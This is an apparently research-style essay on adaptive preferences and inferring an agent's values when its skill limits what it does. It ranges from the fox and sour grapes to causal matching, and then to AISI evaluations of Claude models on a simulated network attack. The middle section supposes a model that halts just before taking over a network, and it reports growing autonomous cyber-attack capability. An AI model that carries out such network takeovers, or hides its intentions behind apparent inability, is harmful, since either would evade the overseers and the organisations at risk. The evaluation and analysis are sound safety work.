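Others deny that adapting makes a preference irrational. Serene Khader points out that a widow who can't expect more food may sensibly prefer that her children eat, either because she cares more about them than about herself or because they will look after her later. Bruckner, in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many preferences that philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018) argues that what is wrong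 with the standard examples, if anything, can't be that the preferences are adaptive.

*Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (2011) defends Elster's worry. The fox cannot be aware of what explains his change of mind, so he hasn't decided for himself what to want. If he had knowingly taught himself to like fruit that grows lower down, the new preference could be his own. This seems right about the fox, but it makes authenticity depend on a mental history that an observer of behaviour can rarely see.

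The label has practical consequences. Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, discusses David Enoch's proposal for identifying which choices of this kind are less than fully autonomous and so, according to Enoch, lack the usual protection against interference by other people. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* offers a way to avoid insulting the widows. Their contentment may be rational and a good guide to their own interests, but still a poor guide to how much healthcare they are owed.

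For preference inference, whether a preference would outlast the inability matters more than whether it is authentic. The observer can test this by lowering the branch so the fox can reach the grapes. If he eats them, either he never disliked them or his dislike depended on their being out of reach. If he walks past them though they are ripe, he doesn't want them now, even if he would have wanted them had he always been able to reach them.

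### Match on the earlier skill

Caring can improve an agent's skill, and failure can make the agent stop caring, so skill and caring can reinforce each other. A girl who finds maths hard at eight may dislike it by nine, stop practising, and be far behind at ten. An observer may want to know how much her dislike explains why she never enters a maths competition at ten.

Causal diagrams don't allow loops, so the observer has to treat her skill at eight and her skill at ten as separate variables. Her skill at eight affects both her dislike and her later absence. It is a good control in Cinelli and colleagues' terms, so the observer should compare her with children who were equally weak at eight. Her skill at ten is partly a result of the dislike, so matching on it would hide the effect of the practice she skipped.

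The same rule applies to the eager program, whose starting skill of 60% gave the right null. The rule requires a measurement from before the preference could affect skill, and observers often don't have one. It also assumes that the agents had similar opportunities afterwards. If the girl's school had no maths teacher for a year, her skill at ten would reflect that as well as her dislike.

### A limit that lapsed

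An agent's limits can disappear faster than one would expect from its record. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's computer network that would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed 22 on average and was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

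Opus 4.6's record gave little evidence of what it would have done with more skill. Given enough skill, one version of the model might finish the attack, while another might always stop at step 31, just before taking over the network. If both usually got stuck about halfway, their records would look the same. They would behave differently only if they became skilled enough to reach step 31.

Mythos Preview's success doesn't fill this gap, because it is a different model and may have different preferences. AISI also told the models to attack, so finishing the attack shows that a model can and will do it when told to, but not that it would start one unprompted. The network had no active defenders, so the limit may still hold on a well-protected one.

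A limit early in a task can also hide everything that comes after it. Mythos Preview at first failed to complete another simulation, Cooling Tower, which targets the systems that run industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office network before reaching those systems, and AISI noted that this didn't necessarily mean it was bad at attacking them. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could easily be due to chance, but together with the first completion of Cooling Tower, it probably reflects a real improvement.

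### Choosing the baseline for the question

Someone who only wants to predict what an agent will do next week should hold its capability fixed at the present level. It doesn't matter to them whether the eager program opens 95% of doors because it practised or because it learns quickly. Either way, if coin flips determine the exits, the program will reach the far exit in about 39% of runs.

But an agent that wants something may acquire the means to get it, so holding its capability fixed produces the largest errors for the agents that care most. A prediction from the eager program's starting skill would have been wrong by a factor of ten. Capability also depends on resources. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview kept making progress as it used more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), up to the limit of 100 million. A prediction based on a small token budget would be too low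 for a user with a large one.

To forecast a more capable successor, the observer should raise the null's capability to the level the successor will probably have. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of security tasks the best models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold a year. Newer models have since exceeded that trend. A null based on last year's skill would therefore be a poor guide to next year's model. The observer also has to raise the real agent's capability, for example by giving it a tool that does the hard part, or the agent's inability will look like dislike.

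Preferences may change along with skill, and not only because of further training. A model that avoided certain tasks because it kept failing at them might stop avoiding them once it succeeds. A current model with borrowed skill may therefore still act on a dislike that a more skilled successor would never have formed. Testing the current model with borrowed skill is better than relying on the old record, but it can't replace testing the successor itself.

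To infer an agent's values, the baseline should let capability vary wherever the agent's own choices shaped it. Whether the agent practises, looks for tools or asks for help is then evidence of what it wants. The risk is that the observer mistakes luck for desire. A child with a piano at home will probably play better than one without, even if they like music equally. *To adjust or not to adjust* (2021) makes a similar point about statistics: an intermediate step may also carry the influence of unmeasured causes, so adjusting for it can remove some bias as well as add some. This is a good reason to match on starting skill and opportunity, but not on everything the agent has learned since.

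The risk of overadjustment is probably smaller for a language model's general skills, because the developer decides what the model practises in training. The risk is larger within a task, where the model can choose whether to take another measurement or look for a better tool.

To assign blame, we have to look at two different times. Suppose a lifeguard can't reach a drowning swimmer because she swims too badly. When we judge the failed rescue, we hold her swimming ability fixed at what it was that day, and she couldn't have saved him. But if she swims badly because she skipped the training her job required, we can blame her for that. When we judge her earlier choices, we should let her ability vary, because it was partly up to her.

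Nearly every inability results partly from an earlier choice. The lifeguard might have been a strong swimmer if she had not preferred chess at age ten, and nobody would blame her for that. We could count only the choices whose results she could have foreseen, but foresight is an ability too, and she may lack it because she never cared to think ahead. Adaptive preferences make this harder. If she lost interest in swimming because nobody would teach her, her lack of practice looks like a choice, but other people seem to bear much of the responsibility for it.
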